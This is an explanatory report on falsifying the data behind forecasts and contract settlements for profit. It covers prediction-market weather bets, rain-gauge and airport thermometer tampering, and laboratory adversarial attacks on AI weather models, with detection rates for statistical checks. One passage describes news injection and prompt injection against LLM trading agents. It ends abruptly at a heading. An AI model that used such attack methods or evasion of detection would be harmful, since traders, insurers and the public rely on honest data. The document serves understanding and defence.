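# Manipulating the inputs of AI forecasting systems for profit in commodity and financial markets

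## How do forecasts become trades, and where can false data enter?

In markets, input manipulation means falsifying data that someone else's forecast or contract depends on, to profit from the error. Traders use models to predict weather, harvests, energy demand and prices. Each model takes in one or more data feeds, which are regular streams of readings, prices or news. A forecasting system consists of the model, its feeds, and the people or programs that act on its output. Some contracts don't depend on a forecast and instead pay out on one published figure, called the settlement source, such as the day's highest temperature at a particular airport. A trader with the right position can profit from a false number in a data feed or a settlement source.

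Public evidence of the practice is patchy and falls into three kinds that deserve different weight. In some cases, prosecutors have brought charges or courts have convicted people. In others, a regulator, newspaper or academic has pointed to suspicious readings or trades, but nobody has proved who was responsible. The rest is laboratory work, in which researchers corrupt the inputs of a model they control and measure how much its output changes. These experiments can show that a model is fragile, but not necessarily that anyone could profit from manipulating it.

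### From a thermometer in Central Park to a payout

A weather station in Central Park, New York, records the air temperature, and the US National Weather Service publishes several forecasts of the next day's high there. One, LAMP, gives hourly statistical guidance for individual stations and uses the latest observations. Another, the National Blend of Models, combines and calibrates the output of many models. Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade event contracts, opens trading on that high at 10 a.m. the day before. Its temperature contracts cover narrow ranges, such as 82–83°F, with an open-ended range at the top and bottom. Each contract pays $1 if the official high falls in its range and nothing otherwise, so a trader who gives a range a 40% chance should buy below 40 cents and sell above.

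Together, the prices form a probability distribution. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) calculated the market's forecast by multiplying the midpoint of each range by its price and adding the results, for 7,590 city-days across seven American cities. In the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was 2.44°F, against 2.70°F for the National Blend. The next day, the Weather Service's daily climate report for the station gave the actual high, and Kalshi paid the holders of the winning range. Gizmodo reported that on 14 August 2026, data from The Weather Company, a private forecaster, replaced the Weather Service's data for settling the New York contract.

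In that older arrangement, one thermometer's readings fed the guidance that traders consult, and its daily maximum decided who got paid. Corrupting the guidance might hardly move these prices. Crosier found that a typical revision of the National Blend, 0.43°F, moved the market's forecast by only 0.016°F, while the Blend moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards it. Traders seem to have known most of the news already, possibly because they watch the live observations themselves. Those were honest revisions, though, and a false one that surprised everybody could have a different effect. A false settlement reading, by contrast, can change who gets paid even if no trader believes it.

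The chain is longer for electricity and gas. At midnight each day, supercomputers in Bologna start processing millions of measurements for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecaster. The conventional method begins with data assimilation, which combines scattered observations with a short forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, and then simulates the physics forward. Since early 2025 the centre has also run an AI model trained on past weather. According to Bloomberg's *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded*, it generates a raw forecast in three minutes, compared with thirty for the supercomputers. About six hours after midnight, traders across Europe check the new forecasts, estimate wind and solar output and demand for heating and cooling, and buy or sell accordingly. Small forecast errors can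 change these calculations. Crosier estimates that around Chicago, each degree Fahrenheit above a daily high of 75°F adds 340 to 480 megawatts to evening peak demand.

False news can also lead to trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading programs built on large language models, gives an invented example. On day 1, an altered headline announcing an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia reaches an agent's news feed. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, then buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. A loss on day 9 prompts a review. By then the false item has been in the agent's memory for over a week, and checking the feed on the day of either purchase would not have revealed it.

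### The contracts

A future is an agreement to buy or sell a set quantity of something at a later date for a price fixed now. Most traders never take delivery. They make the opposite trade before that date and keep, or pay, the difference. Weather affects futures prices through supply and demand. On 20 January 2026, as Americans turned up their heating, traders bought and sold 2,576,346 natural gas futures and options on CME Group's exchanges, 15% above the previous record, according to *CME Group Achieves Record Natural Gas Futures and Options Trading Volume* (Dharap, 2026).

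Weather derivatives pay out based on the weather itself. According to Artemis' *Prediction market Kalshi partners with The Weather Company for weather hedge settlements*, traders have bought and sold them on exchanges and in private deals since the 1990s. CME Group lists products tied to average monthly and seasonal weather in 18 cities. A gas supplier that sells less in a mild winter can hold one that pays more as the winter gets milder. Because such a contract averages the weather over weeks, a single false afternoon reading changes the payout very little.

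Event contracts pay a fixed amount or nothing. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day. A buyer pays 75 cents, 10 inches fall, and the buyer collects $1. If 7.9 inches had fallen, the buyer would have lost the whole 75 cents. Because the whole payout depends on which side of a threshold the measurement falls, the contract suits a hedger who wants certainty, but also anyone able to slightly alter a measurement that is already close to the threshold. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). Weather is a small part of that. Kalshi told Bloomberg that its weather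 and climate volume was heading for $1.1 billion a year, six times the level of a year before (*Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You*, republished in Claims Journal, 2026).

Parametric insurance pays when a measured value crosses a threshold, without proof of loss. A farmer with a drought policy gets the money if the rain gauge shows too little rain, even if the crop survives, and gets nothing if the crop dies while the gauge stays above the threshold. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Green (2026), in *Is a Kalshi-style weather contract insurance?*, reports that Daniel Schwarcz thinks basis risk also limits how far event contracts can serve as protection. Schwarcz distinguishes insurance by insurable interest, meaning that the buyer has something to lose from the event. Event contracts don't require this, so someone with no crop can bet on the rain and have a motive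 to falsify a reading.

### Who trades on AI forecasts

In 2024 more than 800 firms held commercial licences for ECMWF data, almost 20% more than the year before, and energy companies held nearly half of them, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe’s Top Forecaster* (2025). ECMWF staff attribute the growth to customers feeding the data into their own machine-learning tools. DXT Commodities, a Swiss trading firm, uses hundreds of computer models to predict how weather will affect power supply and demand. In November 2025 Google DeepMind released its WeatherNext 2 model with extra tools for energy traders, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Latest AI Weather Model Targets Energy Traders* (2025). Hedge funds have also built weather teams, and Citadel's has about two dozen specialists, according to Hedgeweek.

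On prediction markets, the traders who use forecasts are smaller and more open about it. Carrier Management (2026) describes Marvin Gabler, co-founder of the Swiss forecasting start-up Jua, who set up a separate investment vehicle and trades maximum-temperature contracts on Polymarket using Jua's AI forecasts. WindBorne Systems, which launches weather balloons and builds an AI model from their data, encouraged an intern to trade on its forecasts to test them. AI is hardly necessary for success, though. One of the most profitable weather traders on Polymarket is a German law student with no training in meteorology.

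Traders are easier or harder to mislead depending on how they use forecasts. A firm that compares hundreds of models will probably notice when one of them goes wrong, or at least give it little weight, while a program that follows a single feed has nothing to compare it with.

### Where false data enters

**Falsifying what a model reads** is the only one of the three routes that works by deceiving a model. The false data may be crude, such as an invented reading or a fabricated news story, or it may be an adversarial input, which is data altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A person may not notice the alteration, because it exploits the way the model weighs its inputs and need not be large. Such alterations are easiest to find with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, because an attacker can then calculate which small changes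 shift the answer most. Many laboratory attacks assume white-box access. Outsiders have no such access to a trading firm's private model, although published weather models come closer to offering it.

If the model reads text, the false data can be text. In information injection, an attacker places false content in a source that an AI agent treats as evidence, as with the Nvidia headline. In prompt injection, the attacker places text that the model mistakes for an instruction.

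**Falsifying the figure on which a contract settles** need not involve a forecasting model. The target may be an instrument or a published record. In August 2026, French authorities were still investigating suspected tampering with a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport. Carrier Management reported that in late 2025 someone altered a think tank's live map of the war in Ukraine for long enough that Polymarket settled a bet as if Russia had taken a city it had not. The change looks like manipulation, but nobody has publicly established who made it or why.

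A vote may also determine how a contract settles. Polymarket leaves many outcomes to UMA, where a participant posts a bond and proposes an answer. The answer stands unless someone objects, in which case holders of UMA's digital token vote. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a market with about $7 million in trading that asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. No qualifying agreement existed, but a proposer answered yes too early, and the market still settled as yes after others challenged the answer. Liu and colleagues treat this as a security failure whatever the voters' motives were, because a wrong answer transfers one side's money to the other.

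Changing a physical thing before anyone measures it is harder to detect than tampering with the instrument. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026), a study of contracts that pay for carbon stored in soil, calls this source manipulation. If a landowner dries out a site, every sensor accurately reports the condition of the altered soil. If all the sensors shift by the same amount, their readings look exactly like those from soil that holds more carbon.

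**Moving a price** by buying or selling the underlying asset can affect contracts that settle on that price and models that use it as an input. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about half in the last ten seconds before settlement, and the price partly reversed straight afterwards. They infer that holders of the contract were pushing the price. The evidence is statistical and nobody has admitted to doing this, so the case is only a suspected one, though among the stronger ones. Provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and whether anyone changed it, would not have flagged the trades, because they were real and no record was false.

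"Spoofing" means different things to engineers and market regulators. Engineers mean signal spoofing, or sending false sensor, navigation or ship-tracking signals, which falsifies the data a model reads. Regulators mean order spoofing, or placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand. Order spoofing can move a price and mislead a program that reads the list of waiting orders.

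### When manipulation pays

Getting false data in is only the start. For a manipulator to come out ahead, five things have to hold:

1. The false data is accepted: it gets past the checks of whoever collects or publishes it.
2. The forecast or the settlement figure changes, and by enough to matter.
3. The market price follows.
4. The manipulator can close the position, or hold it until it pays.
5. The gain exceeds the cost and the risk of being caught.

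Whether a false reading is accepted depends on the data it is checked against. Claims Journal reports that The Weather Company, which draws on more than 400,000 personal weather stations, compares observations with nearby stations and with model output before Kalshi uses them to settle trades. A suspicious spike is not proof of tampering, because a sensor in direct sun can read too hot, as WindBorne's chief executive learned through trading. Comparison may also get harder as contracts cover smaller areas. In November 2026 Kalshi began offering trades on the weather in areas as small as a square kilometre, according to CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026), and an area that size may contain one station or none.

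Many attacks fail at the second condition. Ren and colleagues cite a laboratory test in which 69% of fabricated news items reached a trading agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. Similarly, an extra half a degree can change the outcome of a temperature contract when the reading is near the edge of a range, but not when it is in the middle.

The routes differ most on the third condition. Somebody who corrupts a forecast has to wait for other traders to believe it and move the price, and judging by Crosier's numbers, traders in at least one market may barely react. Corrupting the settlement figure avoids this step, because the contract pays on that figure whatever traders believe.

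A manipulator needs willing counterparties to close the position. Gabler considers Polymarket's weather contracts still too thinly traded for a fund of any size, which also limits what a manipulator could win there. Natural gas futures could absorb a very large position, but thousands of traders using many sources set their price, so one bad feed is unlikely to move it far.

The last condition is that the scheme must make money on average, which requires pG − (1 − p)L to be greater than C + qF. Here p is the chance that the scheme works, G the gain if it does, L the loss on the position if it does not, C the cost of carrying it out, q the chance of being caught and F the penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that wrong settlements are so tempting because contracts on the losing side trade near zero once the true outcome is clear. L is therefore tiny, and each contract would redeem at full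 value if the settlement came out wrong. They propose raising F by making voters put up a stake, which they lose if a second review finds that they backed a wrong answer. The stake needed to control the vote must be at least as large as the potential gain, which the protocol estimates from the value of the contracts outstanding. Somebody who tampers with a thermometer has put up no such stake, so the courts or the exchange must impose F, and q depends on somebody noticing the false reading.

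## What happened when weather instruments were tampered with for money?

American courts have punished this kind of tampering at least once. Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers of Springfield, Colorado, tampered with rain gauges in the southeast of the state between July 2016 and June 2017 to collect insurance money, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). French police have a more recent case at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, but no one has publicly identified a culprit.

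### Rain gauges in Colorado

The US Department of Agriculture funds crop insurance that pays farmers and ranchers when less rain or snow falls than usual. As with the drought policy described earlier, payouts depend only on the recorded rainfall. By stopping the gauges from measuring properly, the two men made their area look drier than it was. Some of the gauges belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent agency of the National Weather Service, so the tampering affected government equipment that other people relied on. A shortage of rain builds up slowly, which may be why the tampering went on for most of a year.

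Both men pleaded guilty. The court sentenced Jagers to six months in prison and Esch to two, and ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims that they had defrauded the government, which brought the total to over $6.5 million. Their guilty pleas established the tampering, but the civil claims remain allegations except for what the men admitted in those pleas.

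Courts normally set restitution at the victim's loss, so the false claims may have brought in about $3.1 million. The men had to pay $6.6 million, a little over twice as much. On those figures, and leaving prison aside, such a scheme would lose money on average only if the chance of getting caught were above roughly 47%.

Detection seems to have depended more on an insider or a neighbour than on the data. A whistleblower sued under a law that lets a private person bring a fraud case on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. Judging by the case numbers, that lawsuit was filed in 2020, three years after the tampering ended, and the criminal case in 2023. The whistleblower died before the settlement, and the estate will receive about $500,000, a seventh of the civil payment. Prosecutors don't attribute the discovery to any comparison with nearby gauges. Rain can soak one farm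 and miss the next, so a dry gauge among wet ones may not have looked strange.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

On Polymarket, people could bet on each day's highest temperature in Paris. The contracts settled on readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped on two evenings in April 2026. On 6 April the temperature rose by about 4°C. On 15 April it reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall, then went from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. Each jump set the highest temperature of its day.

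A daily maximum is unusually easy to distort because a single high reading can set it and later readings cannot lower it. A five-degree jump lasting half an hour would raise the day's average by only about 0.1°C.

The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million between them, and each drew more than double the usual volume for a daily Paris temperature contract that month. That is weak evidence of a plot, since a strange reading would itself bring in traders. Individual bets look more suspicious. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* identifies two accounts that won, and NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) identifies a third. Together they give this picture:

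| Date | Account | Bet | Stake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Hoaqin | High of 21°C | $735 | Nearly $14,000 |
| 6 April | Hoaqin | High would not be 18°C | Unknown | $2,200 |
| 15 April | xX25Xx | High would not be 18°C | $119 | $21,398 |
| 15 April | Jiuzhou | High of 22°C | $500 | Over $2,500 |

The gains add up to about $40,000. xX25Xx made a profit of $21,398 on a stake of $119, which means buying contracts that paid out $1 for about half a cent each. That price implies that, before the jump, traders were almost certain the day's high would stay at 18°C.

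News outlets published several other totals, mostly by combining or rounding the same wins. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, a CNN report by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, gives $14,000 for the first evening and $20,000 for the second. These add up to $34,000, the figure in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, which credits all of it to one unknown user. (The hairdryer claim comes from online speculation, and in spring 2026 no authority had confirmed how anyone interfered with the sensor.) Euronews (2026) reports a profit of almost €30,000 for a single user on 6 April, which looks like the same total converted into euros and assigned to one day. Euronews also dates the second jump to 19 April, the day Polymarket stopped using the station, while Insurance Journal, working from the station's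 data, puts it on 15 April.

Sources also disagree about some of the bets. Kennedy and colleagues say the winner on 6 April had picked 22°C. DL News says 21°C, and its version is probably more reliable because it gives the account name and stake. Insurance Journal cites Polymarket data showing that xX25Xx bet against 18°C, but other reports describe a bet on 22°C. Either bet would have won, since the recorded high was 22°C.

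None of this proves that the account holders touched the thermometer, or that one person controlled more than one account. Some people routinely buy very cheap contracts in the hope of a rare win. A trader watching live readings could also have seen the temperature climb and bought before others reacted. But NPR reports that xX25Xx's winning bet was 20 times the account's typical bet, and that the user deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Hoaqin's account was less than a month old. These details make an innocent explanation less likely, but a prosecutor would still need to connect a person to the airport.

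The evidence of interference is much stronger than the evidence about who did it. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data processing system, and told DL News that it was relying on "physical findings" as well as its analysis of the readings.

### Where the French investigation stands

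On 4 May 2026 the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and assigned it to OFAC, the national police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the ANJ, the French gambling regulator. Carrier Management still described the case as open in August, and no arrest or charge appears to have become public since.

On 16 July the ANJ's president ordered internet providers to block Polymarket throughout France. The order is based on the site's promotion of unlicensed gambling, so it does not establish whether anyone tampered with the thermometer, although the ANJ did cite the weather bets as ones that appeared rigged. The regulator also said the case had exposed the lack of identity checks on Polymarket's platforms for French and European users. This could be one reason the inquiry is slow, since an account name does not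 directly identify a person. Polymarket is contesting the block (Bayard, 2026, *Bloqué en France, Polymarket contre-attaque*), but says its talks with the French authorities have been constructive.

Polymarket didn't answer reporters' questions about the contracts. On 19 April, it began settling Paris temperature bets using readings from another airport, Le Bourget. Engadget found no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return winnings, so the traders who had bet on 18°C bore the losses from the false reading.

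### Who noticed

The Paris jumps were noticed quickly because many people were watching the same temperature readings for different reasons. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, spotted the first jump the same evening, and the association reported both to Météo-France. Traders and independent meteorologists discussed the readings on a French weather forum. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, compared the airport with other stations nearby and found that none had recorded the spike, although a real five-degree rise in air temperature at the airport should have shown up at least faintly at those stations.

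Ruben Hallali is a meteorologist who once worked at Météo-France, and his firm certifies the weather data behind parametric insurance, including policies for clients at the airport. A false reading there could have cost an insurer money or denied a client a payout. Hallali told Insurance Journal that his firm's work was why he could spot the manipulation so fast. He told DL News that in 15 years of operational meteorology he had not seen such a sharp jump occur naturally at one station, let alone during the period that decided a bet.

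Even so, quick detection did not prevent the second jump, and it has not led to a public accusation against anyone. Enthusiasts raised the alarm on 6 April, but Polymarket kept the same settlement source for another 13 days, and the larger of the known wins came on 15 April. The Colorado scheme, by contrast, ran for most of a year before somebody came forward who knew enough to bring a case. A suspicious graph does not identify the person responsible, and being identified is the risk that matters to a would-be manipulator.

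Tampering can also harm people who placed no bets. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the Charles de Gaulle readings to choose runways and plan take-offs and landings. Hallali called errors in such data potentially dangerous.

### A much older fraud

People have long tried to cheat at weather betting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, by the historian Jamie Pietruska, begins with rain betting in India. In 1871 the New York Times reported that speculators there sometimes interfered with the equipment that measured the rain, although one 19th-century newspaper thought the game offered "no opportunity for cheating" because nobody could make it rain. The Times report is a single account from a distant newspaper, and it names no culprit.

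By the 1920s, gambling syndicates in several large American cities were running lotteries on the daily temperature. One in Albany reportedly sold 20,000 tickets a day. The government temperature figures printed in newspapers decided the winners. In St. Louis and elsewhere, gamblers offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. Others altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to newspaper offices. The Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to reject any report with erasures on it, a simple early check on provenance.

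Pietruska does not report convictions for these alterations, and a bribe offer does not show that anyone accepted it. But the article does show that gamblers could target the official who recorded the reading or the boy who delivered it, as well as the thermometer. Insurance Journal mentions a modern equivalent outside weather, in which an Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

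In 1929 there was talk in New Orleans of newspapers withholding weather data for a month to keep it from gamblers. The head of the Weather Bureau objected that the public needed the information. Airports have the same problem, because their weather stations have to keep publishing whether or not people bet on the readings.

Traders today don't need a local syndicate, and honest forecasting can also pay well. Marketplace's *What the sordid history of weather gambling can teach us* (2026) features a Chicago-area meteorologist who says he has made nearly $30,000 in weather and climate markets. The known gains from two evenings in Paris were larger.

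### No forecasting model had to be fooled

The Colorado scheme, and the Paris one if the French police are right to suspect it, worked by corrupting readings that triggered payments directly.

AI weather models may have received the false Paris temperatures, since forecasters everywhere use station data. But no tampering, in Paris or in the older episodes, is known to have deceived an AI model and produced a profitable trade. A trading program that relied on the Charles de Gaulle reading on 15 April would have done well, because the contract settled on that reading, and traders who had judged the weather correctly lost money.

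These cases are good evidence that people will tamper with an instrument for money and that a single reading can be worth thousands of dollars. They provide very little evidence about whether the same false readings would mislead a large AI forecasting system, which combines many sources.

### Why the readings matter to people who don't bet

Prediction-market prices are becoming forecasts themselves. In Crosier's September 2026 study, Kalshi beat the National Blend, the best single public forecast, by about 10% in the first hour and by 11% on the morning of the forecast day. Kalshi did better in six of the seven cities. The exception was Miami, where tropical air keeps temperatures steady and the public forecast is already accurate. Kalshi's advantage was greatest where and when forecasting is hard, such as in Chicago, Philadelphia and New York in winter, when a forecaster has to time the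 arrival of a cold front.

The 10% figure somewhat overstates the market's advantage. Crosier also built a weighted combination of all six public forecasts, refitted each day using only past data, and the market beat it by 3% in the first hour. Someone willing to do the statistical work could get most of the benefit from free forecasts. Brown (2026), which Crosier cites, found much the same pattern on another exchange, ForecastEx. The market beat every individual forecast there, but its lead over a corrected combination was much smaller.

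Even small improvements in weather forecasts matter to an electricity grid. Crosier estimates that replacing the best public forecast with the market's would remove over a hundred megawatts of scheduling error in the Chicago area on a summer day, arguably worth tens of thousands of dollars. The public will also see Kalshi's probabilities, which The Weather Company is adding to The Weather Channel app and weather.com (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*).

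The price of a temperature contract predicts what the settlement source will report. Normally this is very close to the actual temperature, but tampering can make the two differ. Suppose traders thought there was a 10% chance that somebody would raise a station's recorded high by 5°F. The forecast from a well-informed market would rise by half a degree, and a utility that used the price to plan for demand would plan for a temperature half a degree too high.

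Based on Crosier's figures, if tampering added a constant bias unrelated to the market's ordinary errors, about 1.2°F would erase the market's first-hour lead over the National Blend, and about 0.6°F would erase its lead over the combined forecast. There is no evidence of such a bias in the seven American cities, and producing one would take frequent tampering at a station, or frequent fear of it. One evening of tampering would barely show in years of data, but it could still mislead anyone who relied on the price that day.

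Comparing the price with a public forecast would not always expose tampering, because both may depend on the same thermometer, and a false reading could push them in the same direction. LAMP, which uses live station observations, improves the public forecasts the most as the day goes on. When Crosier removed it from the combined forecast, the market's lead on the final morning rose from 3% to 6.4%.

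## Can altered observations mislead AI weather models?

A single thermometer at Charles de Gaulle settled a bet, but a global weather model starts from millions of readings, so one false temperature normally has little effect on its forecast. Researchers have shown that very small changes spread across the whole starting state can make some AI models predict storms and heat waves that never happen. This evidence all comes from laboratories, and *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for ECMWF, reported no such attack outside theoretical settings.

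### From scattered readings to a forecast

A weather model represents the atmosphere as a grid, with values for variables such as temperature, wind and humidity at each point and at several heights. Readings rarely fall exactly on the grid points. Satellites supply nearly 90% of them, and the rest come from land stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft and ships. A satellite in polar orbit scans the whole planet about every 12 hours. Data assimilation uses these readings to correct a recent short forecast, called the background, and the result is called the analysis.

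The system looks for the state that best fits both the readings and the short forecast, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. For a single temperature, the estimate equals the forecast plus w × (reading − forecast), where w = b²/(b² + o²). Here b is the typical size of the forecast's error, called background error, and o is the typical size of the reading's error, called observation error. Suppose the forecast is 15°C and a thermometer reads 17°C. If both are usually wrong by about 1°C, w is one half and the estimate is 16°C. If the thermometer is usually wrong by 3°C, w falls to a tenth and the estimate is 15.2°C. The same weight applies to a false reading, so it also moves the estimate only part of the way from the forecast to the reading.

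A reading also changes the estimated weather around it. Forecasting centres run many slightly different forecasts and use the differences between them to work out how far each correction should spread. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of one temperature reading over the North Pacific that differed from the forecast by 1°C. The resulting wind corrections formed a rotating pattern around the reading, much as physical theory predicts.

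Before any of this, quality checks remove readings that disagree with their neighbours, change implausibly over time or lie too far from the best estimate. These checks would probably have caught the five-degree jump in Paris. But they are designed to catch faulty instruments, and they miss changes smaller than ordinary measurement error.

The forecasting model runs on the finished analysis. Google trained GenCast on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather going back to 1940. To predict the weather 12 hours ahead, GenCast starts with random noise and refines it in steps, using the current analysis and the one from 12 hours earlier. It then uses that prediction as input for the next 12 hours, so four rounds give a two-day forecast. Because the noise is random, repeated runs differ, and the spread across a set of runs (an ensemble) indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

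### Inventing extreme weather

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tried to make GenCast predict extreme weather at a chosen place while keeping the changes to the analysis too small to notice. They assumed an attacker who has white-box access to the model and can alter the analysis's grid values. The changes must stay within a size limit and average zero for each variable.

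Imgrund and colleagues capped the added noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error to represent control of one satellite. About 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation system, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. The researchers chose a lower figure because no one knows exactly how much any one satellite contributes.

In one study, researchers randomly chose 100 sites, including Leipzig, Suez and Los Angeles, from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and gave each a random date in 2022. They altered the data two days before the target date to try to push the forecast of wind, temperature or rainfall past a threshold for extreme weather. They set the threshold by finding the largest departure from normal at each location in each year, taking the 99th percentile of those yearly maxima, and averaging it over the globe.

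| Forecast variable | Noise increase needed to cross the threshold | Average change in the forecast at the 0.25% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (12-hour average) | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6°C |
| Rainfall in 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm |

The wind figure is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Sites further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but even the most resistant needed less than the cap. Two earlier methods, which other researchers had designed for image generators and robots, did much worse. Neither reached the wind or rainfall threshold within the cap, and only one reached the temperature threshold. All these figures are averages over sites and dates, and the study does not give an attack success rate.

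### What the percentages mean

In the experiments, the attack could alter every value on the grid by a small amount, and the 0.08% in the table measures how much the noise grew. The abstract's claim that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements sounds as if it falsifies one reading in a thousand and leaves the rest alone. The comparison with a single satellite comes from the rough calculation above, not from an experiment that altered one satellite's readings.

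The percentages also make the changes look tens of times smaller than they were. Independent errors combine as squares, so raising the total noise by 0.25% takes added noise of about 7% of the background error, because √(1.0025² − 1) is roughly 0.07. A rise of 0.08% takes about 4%. The paper doesn't explicitly say that its percentages are rises in total noise, but its charts are labelled as an increase in noise. This reading also fits *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026), which reran the attack with a limit of 0.07, following the original code. If the background error at some point is 1°C, the changes there would typically be a few hundredths of a degree, which is still tiny.

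Small errors in a starting state normally grow, roughly doubling each day according to *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, an error of 0.07°C would reach about 0.3°C after two days, but the attack produced one of 24.6°C. Either the attack found rare patterns to which the real atmosphere is extremely sensitive, or it exploited faults in GenCast. The difference matters for defence because a fault in one model may not exist in another.

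### Hiding real events

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to erase or move three famous events in the forecasts, making changes up to the cap about two and a half days before each event's peak.

Cyclone Amphan struck India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast correctly forecast heavy rain from the unaltered observations, but none in the target region from the altered ones. The intermediate steps of the altered forecast looked believable, with the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land.

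Altered observations also removed the record-breaking European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast, including in neighbouring areas that Imgrund and colleagues had not targeted. However, the model predicted 5–10°C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question. The researchers had aimed for the lowest possible temperature and think that a more moderate target would avoid such implausible values.

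For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers aimed to lower the predicted wind near New Orleans and raise it at another point on the coast. The predicted track moved to the second point. The researchers picked all three cases for their importance, so the results show what is possible with GenCast but not how often it would work.

### Would a statistical test notice?

An attack of this kind adds noise, so the altered analysis should vary slightly more than an unaltered one. Imgrund and colleagues looked for this difference with a chi-square test, a standard check for whether numbers vary more than expected. With just enough noise to cross the extreme-weather threshold, the average chance of detection was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The same test detected the two earlier methods more than 95% of the time, except for one of them on temperature, which it detected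 46% of the time.

The defender in the test had knowledge that no forecasting centre has. The test treated background error as the only source of natural noise, with a constant size that was known exactly. In reality, observation errors add more noise, both kinds of error vary in size, and nobody knows either size precisely. A rise of under 0.1% would disappear among those uncertainties, and a test sensitive enough to find it would raise many false alarms.

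The test was also weak because it measured only the total amount of variation and ignored its pattern. An alteration can contain a normal amount of noise but put it in odd places, such as at heights with little physical connection to the forecast event. In the conference version, Imgrund and colleagues accept that a check for physical inconsistencies might do better, since they had not required the changes to obey physical relationships. They add that unaltered observations break these relationships too.

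The low detection rates also come from the smaller attacks. Producing hurricane-force winds and a 24.6°C error required the full 0.25% allowed, and more noise is easier to detect. The earlier method, which was detected 46% of the time, needed almost the full 0.25% to reach the temperature threshold, so an attack at that cap would probably be detected far more than 3% of the time.

### A second model

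In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 weather variables. They assumed white-box access to the model and altered ERA5 data, taken from 2018 onwards at six-hour intervals, to make a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected 120 hours ahead. With no limit on the changes, the forecast of global temperature came closer to this false target than to the true temperatures. A meteorologist could easily spot such changes, so they then restricted the attack to surface temperature, and after that to a smooth patch over South America.

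FourCastNet copes well with random noise. The temperature-only change was 0.565 times the total size of the random noise that the model tolerates, and the South American change was 0.105 times that size. Both altered the forecast substantially, but the forecast from the South American change did not match the target, perhaps because the model mixes information between regions and dilutes a local change.

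The two ratios compare totals, and the comparison noise covers all 20 variables over the whole globe. The regional change affected one variable on about 6% of the grid. Per altered value, the regional change was about twice the size of the noise, and the temperature-only change was about two and a half times the size of the noise. Arif and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they ran no detection test, and at these sizes a check of surface temperature alone might well find them. They also used a single starting state and report no success rate over different dates.

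According to both studies, a model's good performance with ordinary noise reveals little about its worst case. Toedtli and colleagues used GraphCast, another Google model, to carry small differences between forecasts through a month of assimilation with real observations. At most heights, the system performed as well as or better than one that used only a physics-based model. So an AI model can handle small natural errors realistically, but this does not rule out that a few carefully chosen changes could mislead it.

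### What a rerun in 2026 found

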